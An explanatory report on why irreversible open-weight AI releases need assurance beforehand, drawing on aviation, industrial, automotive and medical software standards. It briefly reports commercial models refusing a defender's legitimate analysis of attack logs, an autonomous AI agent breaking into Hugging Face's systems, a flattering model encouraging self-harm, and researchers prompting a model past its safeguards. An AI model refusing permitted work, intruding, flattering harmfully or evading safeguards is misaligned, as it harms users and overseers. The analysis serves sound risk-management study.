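# Assurance standards before irreversible AI releases: what open-weight models can take from safety-critical software

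## What is an open-weight release, and why can it not be undone?

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it and modify it. Researchers value these releases because they can look inside the model, and businesses value them because they can keep their data on their own machines. However, the developer cannot take back the copies that people have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Developers therefore need to establish almost all of the assurance for a model before they publish its weights. Assurance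 means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and other safety-critical industries have long demanded such evidence before software enters service.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model consists of very large files of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that runs the user's text through them. A model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" because training set its weights to certain values, not because someone typed in a table of capitals. This makes a model harder to repair than a tax program, in which a programmer can usually find the faulty line. Unwanted behavior in a model has no single location among its billions of weights.

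People can use a closed model only through a service that the developer controls. Someone using Anthropic's Claude, for example, sends text to a server and gets text back, but never receives the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so a hospital could copy its files to a machine, disconnect that machine from the internet and go on using the model for years without Moonshot's knowledge. An open-weight release is not necessarily open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that information, outsiders can examine the finished model but cannot retrace how the developer made it.

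Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a downloaded model on its old contracts so that new drafts follow the house style. This may also unintentionally weaken the model's safety training, because even harmless and widely used datasets can have that effect, as Tse and colleagues note. Tampering is any deliberate change to a released model's weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or draw out capabilities.

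Safeguards can be built-in or external. A built-in safeguard is a protection that training puts into the model's weights. If a developer trains a model to decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, every copy of the model has that protection. An external safeguard is separate from the model. A typical one is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads each request and stops suspicious ones before the main model answers.

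Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits such filters with preventing accidents, stopping unsophisticated misuse and giving other developers something to build on. But anyone who holds the weights can leave the filter off. Safeguards built into the model cannot be left off in this way, though the institute warns that a few dozen training examples can undo current versions in minutes.

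### Repairing a closed model

In June 2026 Anthropic used most of the available remedies in under three weeks. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt the model past those safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

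Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to an older model. Anthropic never accepted that the flaw justified a recall, and its own tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Still, a very widely used product became unavailable within hours and returned on July 1, nineteen days later, with a repair that no user had to install.

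Anthropic did not need to change the model's weights for this, but developers sometimes do, or they restore an earlier set. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which outside evaluators found to be excessively flattering and to encourage self-harm. OpenAI returned to the previous version. They contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could only have published corrected weights and hoped that people would replace the copies they already had.

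The developer of a closed model can also see who uses it and for what, so it can ban accounts and search past traffic for signs of abuse. Anthropic required customer data on Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to allow such searches. The developer of an open-weight model has neither the accounts nor the traffic, so it may never learn that a flaw is causing harm.

| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
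|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | Developer can examine requests | Developer depends on reports from outside |
| Adding a filter | Reaches every user at the next request | Each holder of a copy decides whether to run it |
| Patching or rolling back | Replaces the version in service | Old copies go on working |
| Banning an account | Ends that user's access | Works only where a company hosts the model |
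| Withdrawing the model | Ends access for everyone | Stops new downloads from that source |

The right-hand column needs a qualification because many people use open-weight models through a company that runs the model and can filter requests and ban customers, just as Anthropic can. But those controls apply only on the company's own servers, and a customer it turns away can download the weights or find another host. The left-hand column also makes closed models look slightly better than they are. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get past safeguards, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers of some closed models can override safety training through developers' paid fine-tuning services. Still, a closed developer gets repeated chances to respond, which is very useful even when each response is imperfect.

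### What still works after publication

The most direct remedy is a takedown, in which the developer or a site such as Hugging Face removes the files. This makes them harder to download, but the UK AI Security Institute expects it only to slow the spread of a harmful model. A takedown cannot remove copies already on private machines, whose owners can upload them elsewhere. A site that acts in the first hour presumably leaves fewer copies behind than one that acts after a month.

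Licence terms give the developer a legal claim against some misusers, but only if they restrict how the model is used, and most do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models carried permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's standard cannot forbid particular uses, because the standard rules out discrimination against any "field of endeavor". Another 17.8% had custom licences with acceptable-use rules, and Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the total, came with a separate use policy. Such rules have some influence on a company with a legal department and a reputation but very little on an anonymous criminal, and they tend to get lost when someone modifies a model and uploads the result under a new name.

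Governments can also apply export controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The order against Fable 5 had a chokepoint because all access ran through one company's service. The day after the order, according to the legal site Lawfare, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence, which let any enterprise download the model and run it on its own hardware. No equivalent order could have removed the model from those machines. An earlier US rule on exporting model weights exempted published weights, on the grounds that the benefits of allowing publication outweighed the risks at the time.

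Hardware is the more promising target for controls. According to an article in Just Security, controls on advanced chip-making equipment still impose real costs and delays, but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that spreads through open weights and fine-tuning communities. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a shortage of chips prevents some people from doing it. But the benefit is limited, because a single well-equipped team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, and nobody else then has to repeat that work.

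The last remedy is replacement. A developer can release a safer and better model in the hope that people abandon the old one, and many probably will, since most users want the better model. But nobody has to switch. A business that has built a product on the old version may delay switching to avoid the work, and a flaw in one popular model can persist in many products that other companies have built on it. Someone exploiting the flaw has a strong reason to keep the old copy, so replacement, like the other three remedies, is most useful for people who meant no harm.

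### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Engineers who work on dangerous equipment distinguish between several kinds of checking. Verification is checking that a product meets its requirements, while validation is checking that those requirements are right for its real use. For example, the specification for a hospital pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein might require a flow of 5 millilitres an hour, give or take 2%. The pump can pass every verification test and still be wrong for a children's ward that needs much finer doses.

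Assurance includes both. It is justified confidence that the pump is acceptably safe for its stated use, based on test results and other evidence, such as records of how the makers designed the pump and who checked their work. Certification, the last step, is a formal decision by a regulator or other authorized body that a product or the process behind it meets the applicable rules. It depends on the quality of all the earlier work.

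An AI evaluation establishes less than verification, validation, an assurance argument or certification. The evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, perhaps a hundred pieces of software with known security holes, and counts how many holes the model finds. This measurement becomes something like verification only if somebody wrote down an acceptable score beforehand. It falls short of validation because the tasks stand in for real uses, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot list because strangers will choose them later, possibly after changing the model. A score can serve as evidence in an assurance argument, but someone still has to explain why finding 40 of 100 holes means the model is safe enough to publish. A good result counts as certification only if a body with authority has agreed to accept it.

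Scores are also weak reassurance because, as Tse and colleagues observe, tests that send in prompts and examine the answers give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. If the testers found 40 flaws, a more skilful user might find 70. That gap is worrying in a closed model, but the developer can respond when such a user appears.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models affects how much harm a faulty release could do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow daily until the next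 release. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The figures also exclude models that laboratories have built but not released, so the distance to the true frontier may be greater.

Other estimates of the lag differ somewhat. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, where misuse is a particular worry, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that figure in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models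 is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate of four to seven months for cybersecurity.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would make the shorter estimates too low. Most of the recent figures fall between three and seven months, with the longer end more likely for cybersecurity.

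A lag of this size offers some protection. By the time the weights of a comparable model appear, people have been using the closed one for months, and its developer has had time to see what they try to do with it. The delay also lowers the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. But the two models are not fully comparable, because the closed one was offered with filters and monitoring that people can leave out when they run the downloaded one.

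Ergo scores on Raschka's index at the level Fable 5 reached in June, when the US government forced Fable 5 out of service three days after its release. The index measures general ability, so the score does not show that Ergo is as good at finding software vulnerabilities or that it has the same flaw. But if a comparable flaw were found in Ergo, whose weights became public on December 1, neither Amazon nor the government could take it out of service as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If nobody can repair a release afterwards, the question is what its developer must show beforehand.

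## How much more evidence does an irreversible release call for?

The answer depends on what the developer could learn by waiting and what would be lost by the delay. Economists worked out the basic reasoning for decisions about destroying wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, showed that conventional cost-benefit analysis approves irreversible steps too readily if the decision-maker could learn something useful first. Their reasoning also shows the conditions under which further testing is a waste of time, and much of the disagreement about open weights is about whether those conditions hold.

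### The value of waiting

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government can predict the crops fairly well, but it does not yet know whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. In the OECD's numbers, keeping the forest is worth 320 if the information turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. Waiting to find out and then clearing the land is worth 140. A government that waits can therefore get 320 by keeping the forest if the information is valuable, or 140 by clearing it if not. A government that clears the forest immediately loses any chance of the 320.

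Economists call the gain from this flexibility quasi-option value. It is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment, either clearing the forest now or preserving it forever. The OECD warns against counting it among the forest's benefits, because it measures only how much better the decision becomes when the government allows for learning.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) distinguishes the irreversibility effect from risk aversion, so the effect applies even to someone who cares only about average outcomes. The paper also explains that the original results covered all-or-nothing choices, and that economists have disagreed about how far the effect extends to choices of degree. Publishing a model's weights is close to all-or-nothing, so the original results fit it reasonably well.

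### A worked example

Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth 100. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 50, so publishing now is worth 100 − 50 = 50. A developer who compared publishing now only with never publishing would publish.

Now suppose a perfect test exists and the delay it causes reduces the value by 10. The developer publishes in the 95% of cases where the model is safe and otherwise keeps it private. This plan is worth 95 − 10 = 85, so the quasi-option value is 35.

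The result changes if the developer can recall the model. Suppose a recall would stop 90% of the harm and a recalled model yields no benefit. Publishing now is then worth 95 − 5 = 90, which is more than the 85 from testing first. The developer should publish, watch for harm and recall the model if necessary.

Real tests are imperfect. If the test misses one dangerous model in five, the developer has a 1% chance of publishing a dangerous model that it believes is safe. Testing first is then worth 76, still much better than publishing an irrevocable model untested.

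| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now, no recall | 100 − (0.05 × 1,000) | 50 |
| Perfect test first | (0.95 × 100) − 10 | 85 |
| Publish now, recall stops 90% of harm | (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 100) | 90 |
| Test that misses one danger in five, no recall | (0.96 × 100) − (0.01 × 1,000) − 10 | 76 |

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much more evidence is worth collecting. Without recall, the perfect test is worthwhile if the loss from delay is below 45. With recall, the limit is 5. Irreversibility also lowers the chance of danger needed to justify testing. If the loss from delay is 10, a developer who can recall the model should test first only when the chance of danger exceeds 10%, while one who can't should test first whenever it exceeds about 1.1%.

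These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm were 100, the developer should publish without the test. If it were 10,000, even the test that catches four out of five dangers would be inadequate, because the 1% chance of a miss would add an expected harm of 100 and bring the plan's value to −14. A developer facing harm that large needs a better test or should not publish. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The same is probably true of AI models, for which nobody has a reliable estimate of either the chance of danger (5% here) or the size of the harm (1,000).

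### What a delay can teach

The example assumes that the developer learns something from the test. If the developer cannot resolve its uncertainty about a model, the OECD's reasoning does not justify delaying the release. A developer that spends three months repeating tests it has already run accepts the drawbacks of delay but learns almost nothing.

A more serious objection is that some harms may become visible only when many people use a technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) finds that if regulators learn this way, society should generally adopt AI faster, so that problems surface sooner and people can react to them. However, it also finds that the case for speed is stronger when adoption is reversible. The argument therefore applies less well to open weights, because publishing them may well reveal a danger quickly,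 but the developer can then do very little about it.

A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by first offering the model as a hosted service, which real people can use and the developer can still withdraw. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar sequence for AI in general, in which a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) likewise concludes that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time.

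Some developers already release open-weight models in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The length of these stages varies widely. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, while Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 after eleven days of hosted access. Eleven days is enough to find an obvious fault but seems short for learning how criminals would use a model.

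Hosted access also leaves a gap in the evidence, because users cannot retrain the model as they could a downloaded copy. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests an intermediate stage in which people fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor them and revoke access. The company, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, admits it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

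### What a delay costs

While a developer waits to release an open model, people go without its benefits. Tse and colleagues identify four kinds of benefit: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader distribution of power over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. According to the report, having more people examine a model should also make its flaws more likely to be found, though this isn't certain.

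Safety research is one of the clearest benefits of open weights. Scientists have found that they can switch off a model's refusals by removing a single direction in its internal activity. This finding is some of the best evidence for caution about open weights, and Thinking Machines points out that researchers understand the weakness only because they could study open weights directly.

Open weights also help defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models as the main driver. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with commercial closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with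 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. We can't tell from one incident how often such refusals happen. A closed provider could offer an emergency mode for identified responders, but Hugging Face needed a model that day, and an open one was available.

Permanence can be an advantage. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes that open weights give users a dependable base that the provider cannot change or discontinue. Customers of Fable 5 had no such assurance. So although the inability to recall a model is a risk for the public, it also guarantees that a hospital relying on the model can keep using it.

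These benefits are hard to value in money. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models, so they had to draw on evidence from related fields, such as an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. A developer should also count only the benefits that open weights add to those of a hosted service. A researcher studying the model's internal activity needs the weights, but most people who want help with a letter do not. Thinking Machines thinks that hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness. If so, delaying a release would forgo fewer benefits, but the company sells such a service and so has an interest in the claim.

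Delaying a release also does harm if it holds back defenders more than attackers. Commey models this by assigning each group an average time to obtain an equivalent model another way, such as through theft or a foreign release. In his illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years and ordinary defenders about 1.43. If the developer withholds the model, these attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and these defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would therefore add more to the defenders' expected capability after a year than to the attackers'. But opportunistic criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model, would gain nearly its full capability.

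A developer might try to help defenders by giving a selected group early access. This works only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey gives the probability as

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protections, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need five months on average and attackers need just over a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it barely helps.

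Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release of weights with built-in safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges he assumed, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. When he widened the ranges, controlled access rose to 32.3% and safeguarded release fell to 33.4%. His comparison is more useful as a list of what a developer would have to measure than as a ranking of policies, and he says six of the most important quantities remain unmeasured.

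### When a similar model is already public

The worked example also assumes that no equivalent model is available. If one is, withholding the new model prevents much less harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) turns this marginal-risk argument into a framework for comparing a release with existing risks and defences. Email filters, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes such messages may add little risk. A model that people can fine-tune to make sexual images of a specific person adds more. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since its defences may be poor.

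In the example, publishing without the test becomes the better choice once the added harm falls below 300, which means more than 70% of the original 1,000 would have happened anyway. The benefits would probably shrink too, because people could already download the other model, and this would raise the 70% threshold. Even so, a lengthy test is not worthwhile for a model that adds almost nothing to the world's dangers.

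Developers use this argument. Thinking Machines released Inkling after concluding that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and DeepSeek has also compared its models with reference models. Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model is no more dangerous than its predecessors "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use.

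Cost is a good reason to ask that second question, because a comparison of capabilities alone doesn't measure it. The UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cybersecurity tasks that both could solve every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the newer model, could do nothing new on those tasks, but an attacker or defender with a fixed budget could use it to attempt about 45 times as many.

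The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small additions accumulate. Suppose each release increases the expected harm from AI misuse by 5% over the day before. No single release looks alarming, but expected harm is 63% higher after ten releases and more than two and a half times the original level after twenty. Each irreversible release also permanently becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a boiling frog and argues that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk to judge each addition against.

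Risk need not accumulate, because defences can improve too, and according to the same report, stronger defences should help keep marginal risk low. A fixed limit on total risk is also rather harsh on the last developer to release a model. That model might push the total over the limit while adding almost nothing, and blocking it would leave nearly all of the danger in place. But every developer can make this argument, including those whose releases used up the margin. A sensible response is to require two comparisons, one with the models available today and one with a baseline from a fixed date. A good result on the first would show only that the release adds little risk, and the second would show how much total risk has changed since that date.

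Neither comparison is currently easy. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones, and Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. A developer who justifies a release by its marginal risk should therefore have to produce the comparison, because the existence of other models does not establish that risk.

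### How far the comparison with flight software holds

Because publishing weights is irreversible, developers have to finish checking a model beforehand, just as engineers have to finish checking a rocket's software before launch. Nobody can repair that software during the few minutes of flight, and in 1996 a software fault destroyed Ariane 501, a European rocket, less than a minute after lift-off.

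The comparison does not apply to all launched software, because launch and distance matter less than whether somebody responsible can still change the software. Engineers often send new software to spacecraft after launch. In 2024 NASA restored readable data from Voyager 1, then about 24 billion kilometres away, by moving some of its code to a different part of the computer's memory. A closed model is more like Voyager than like Ariane, since its developer can still change it.

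Published weights are harder to assure than a rocket's flight software in two respects. Flight software normally has one operator, who runs the version that the engineers checked on hardware they know. A published model has thousands of operators, and some will run altered versions that nobody has checked. The people altering it may also be trying to defeat its safeguards, whereas the wind and vibration that a rocket must withstand are not deliberate attacks. Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines therefore trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests and tested those too.

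The rocket is the harder case in another respect, because a fault in its software can destroy it in seconds. A dangerous model does harm only when somebody uses it, and other people can prepare. If a model is good at finding security holes, software companies can repair the holes even though nobody can repair the model. In the worked example, publishing without a test would be the better choice only if such preparations prevented more than 70% of the harm. With several months' notice, defenders might manage that for some kinds of cyberattack. They would have a much harder time if the model helped someone make a pathogen for which there was no vaccine.

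## How do safety-critical industries decide how much rigour software needs?

Safety-critical industries grade software by the harm it could do. The grade, called an assurance level, determines how much work the developer must finish before anyone relies on the software. The main standards for aircraft, industrial plant, cars, spacecraft and medical devices all use some version of this system. None of them raises the level on the grounds that the maker cannot patch or recall the product later. The nearest thing to an exception is NASA's rules for uncrewed missions, which include the ability to service a spacecraft as a minor factor.

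### From hazard to level

Engineers begin by listing the hazards, or ways a system could hurt someone. They judge the worst realistic outcome of each one, look up the corresponding level of rigour, and do the work it requires. On an airliner, software that moves the rudder could cause a crash, so it gets the strictest treatment. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives passenger entertainment as an example of a system whose failure should not affect safety. The maker of an entertainment system mainly has to show that it cannot interfere with anything important.

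The required level of rigour is only as reliable as the list of hazards used to set it. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the reasoning behind the main standard for aircraft software and found that it relies on a separate safety process to set the right level. If that process misses a hazard, programmers can meet every requirement in the standard and still do too little to make the software safe.

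These lists mostly cover accidents. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the automotive standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behavior. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events that engineers must consider, and aviation has separate standards for security. An AI model that writes working malware for a criminal has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so a developer who copied these definitions would miss much of the misuse that makes people worry about open weights.

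### Aircraft

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. It has five levels, based on the worst effect faulty software could have on the aircraft and the people in it. Each level has a number of objectives, such as showing that the tests cover every requirement. The objective counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, and the effects from the FAA.

| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Objectives |
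|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 69 |
| C | Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly with injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | 0 |

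Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European regulator's guidance on the standard, a company should satisfy every objective for its software's level, so it cannot make up for a missing test with a good design review. The number of objectives in the table drops most between levels C and D. Levels A and B have almost the same number, but level A requires more thorough testing and more checking by people who did not write the software.

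### The one-in-a-billion figure

The target of less than one failure in a billion flight hours applies to an aircraft's systems, though people often mistake it for a requirement on level A software because tables like Rapita Systems' print the rate beside that level. The FAA expects any catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, to have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in total. At that rate, the expected number of such events would be 0.09, which fits the FAA's description of an event that nobody expects to happen in the whole life of an aircraft type.

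DO-178C does not assign a failure probability to any software level, and safety engineers may not convert a level into a failure rate for use in the calculation for the aircraft. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail by running a thousand pumps until they wear out, but software does not wear out. A mistake in the code gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, and a complex system has too many possible conditions to test them all. The FAA therefore distinguishes failures from errors, such as mistakes in the requirements or the design. For complex systems it accepts "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where errors would have worse effects.

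Even for hardware, the FAA does not rely on a low calculated failure rate alone, which it treats as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". It also does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Aviation does not require a one-in-a-billion failure rate of its own software, so a regulator who demanded one from an AI model would be going beyond aviation practice.

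### Industrial plant

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level has two target failure rates, one for protection needed no more than once a year and one for functions needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of frequent or continuous use |
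|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the reactor would explode once every 10 years without protection, and the company and its regulator will tolerate one explosion every 5,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most one in every 500 times it is needed, or 0.2%, which puts it in SIL 2.

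The rates apply to the whole safety function, including the pressure sensor, the valve and the software. For the software itself, IEC 61508 recommends development and testing techniques, more strongly at higher levels. So "SIL 3 software" means software built with the methods for SIL 3, and nobody has measured its failure rate. European railway software standards also use four SILs, with a basic level below them. Nuclear engineers sort functions into categories A, B and C by their importance to safety.

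### Cars, and the example of automatic braking

The automotive standard, ISO 26262, combines three ratings for each hazard in each driving situation.

| Factor | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0, no injuries | S3, fatal injuries |
| Exposure: how often the situation occurs | E0, almost never | E4, very frequently |
| Controllability: whether people can avoid the harm | C0, easily | C3, with difficulty or not at all |

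*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) suggests adding the three numbers as a shortcut for the standard's lookup table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level, while 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B and 7 gives ASIL A. A hazard with a total of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality management.

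Automatic emergency braking, for example, stops the car when the driver fails to react to something ahead. One hazard is that it brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. The car behind could hit it at high speed and kill someone, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time on motorways with other cars behind them, so the exposure is E4. Neither driver has much time to react, so the controllability is C3. The total is 10, which gives ASIL D.

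Another hazard is that the system does not brake for a stationary car the driver has not seen. This could also be fatal (S3), and the driver cannot avoid a car they have not noticed (C3). But drivers rarely miss a stationary car altogether, so the exposure might be E1. The total is 7, which gives ASIL A.

The engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the system must not brake hard without cause". The requirements derived from a goal, including those for the software, inherit its level, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains. If the same code serves both goals, it normally has to meet ASIL D. A monitor that cancels false braking is one way to meet the goal, but promising to add one does not lower the level, because the standard has engineers assess the system without its internal safety mechanisms, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional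 safety development* (2020).

These ratings are illustrative. A real team might instead decide that most drivers behind could brake in time, choose C2 and arrive at ASIL C. The German car industry publishes exposure ratings for many situations, but controllability often depends on the judgment of experienced testers.

The exposure rating can also give odd results for systems designed for rare events. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) applied the method to emergency manoeuvres and got ASIL A or no ASIL at all for some dangerous scenarios because they were so rare. It concluded that the levels could not determine the system's safety goals. An AI developer who used an exposure scale would probably have the same problem with attempts to make a biological weapon, which are very rare but potentially catastrophic. The aviation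 levels have no such scale, so they seem a better starting point for such harms.

### Spacecraft and medical devices

NASA classifies software mainly by what it is for. Class A is software for spacecraft that carry people, and Class B covers other spacecraft and large aircraft. Class C includes software for mission support and major research facilities, and Classes D to F are for research and office software. Because purpose is an imperfect guide to danger, NASA separately decides whether each piece of software is safety-critical. The class and this decision together determine the minimum requirements.

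IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three classes. Software is in Class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, Class B if the worst result is a less serious injury, and Class A if it creates no unacceptable risk. The order is the reverse of aviation's, so Class A is the least strict. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail when they choose a class, so they don't have to guess how often it will.

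Safety classifications can take account of protections outside the software. If a drug pump has a mechanical valve that makes a dangerous dose impossible, its software may belong in a lower class. A developer of open weights could not claim the same allowance for a filter that users can remove.

### Whether the maker can repair the product

Controllability in ISO 26262, the factor that seems closest to covering recalls, concerns what people can do in the moments before an accident. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes it as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm. A recall months later does not help that driver. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) refers more loosely to "the driver or system", but the system would still have to act before the crash.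 Some versions of the IEC 61508 method include a similar factor for whether people can avoid the danger.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that controllability already fits badly when a car has no driver. Someone could extend it to cover the maker's ability to stop a harm that has begun. A hosted model might then rate C1 and published weights C3, which would raise a severe and frequent hazard from ASIL B to ASIL D. But this would be a new rule with no precedent in the car industry.

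In aviation, the severity categories depend partly on whether the crew can cope with a failure, but not on whether the manufacturer can correct the software. EASA's guidance on software that airlines can update without removing the equipment from the aircraft, where an allowance for easy repair would most naturally appear, does not offer a lower assurance level. It adds precautions, such as protection against incomplete loading and against someone accidentally starting an update during cruise.

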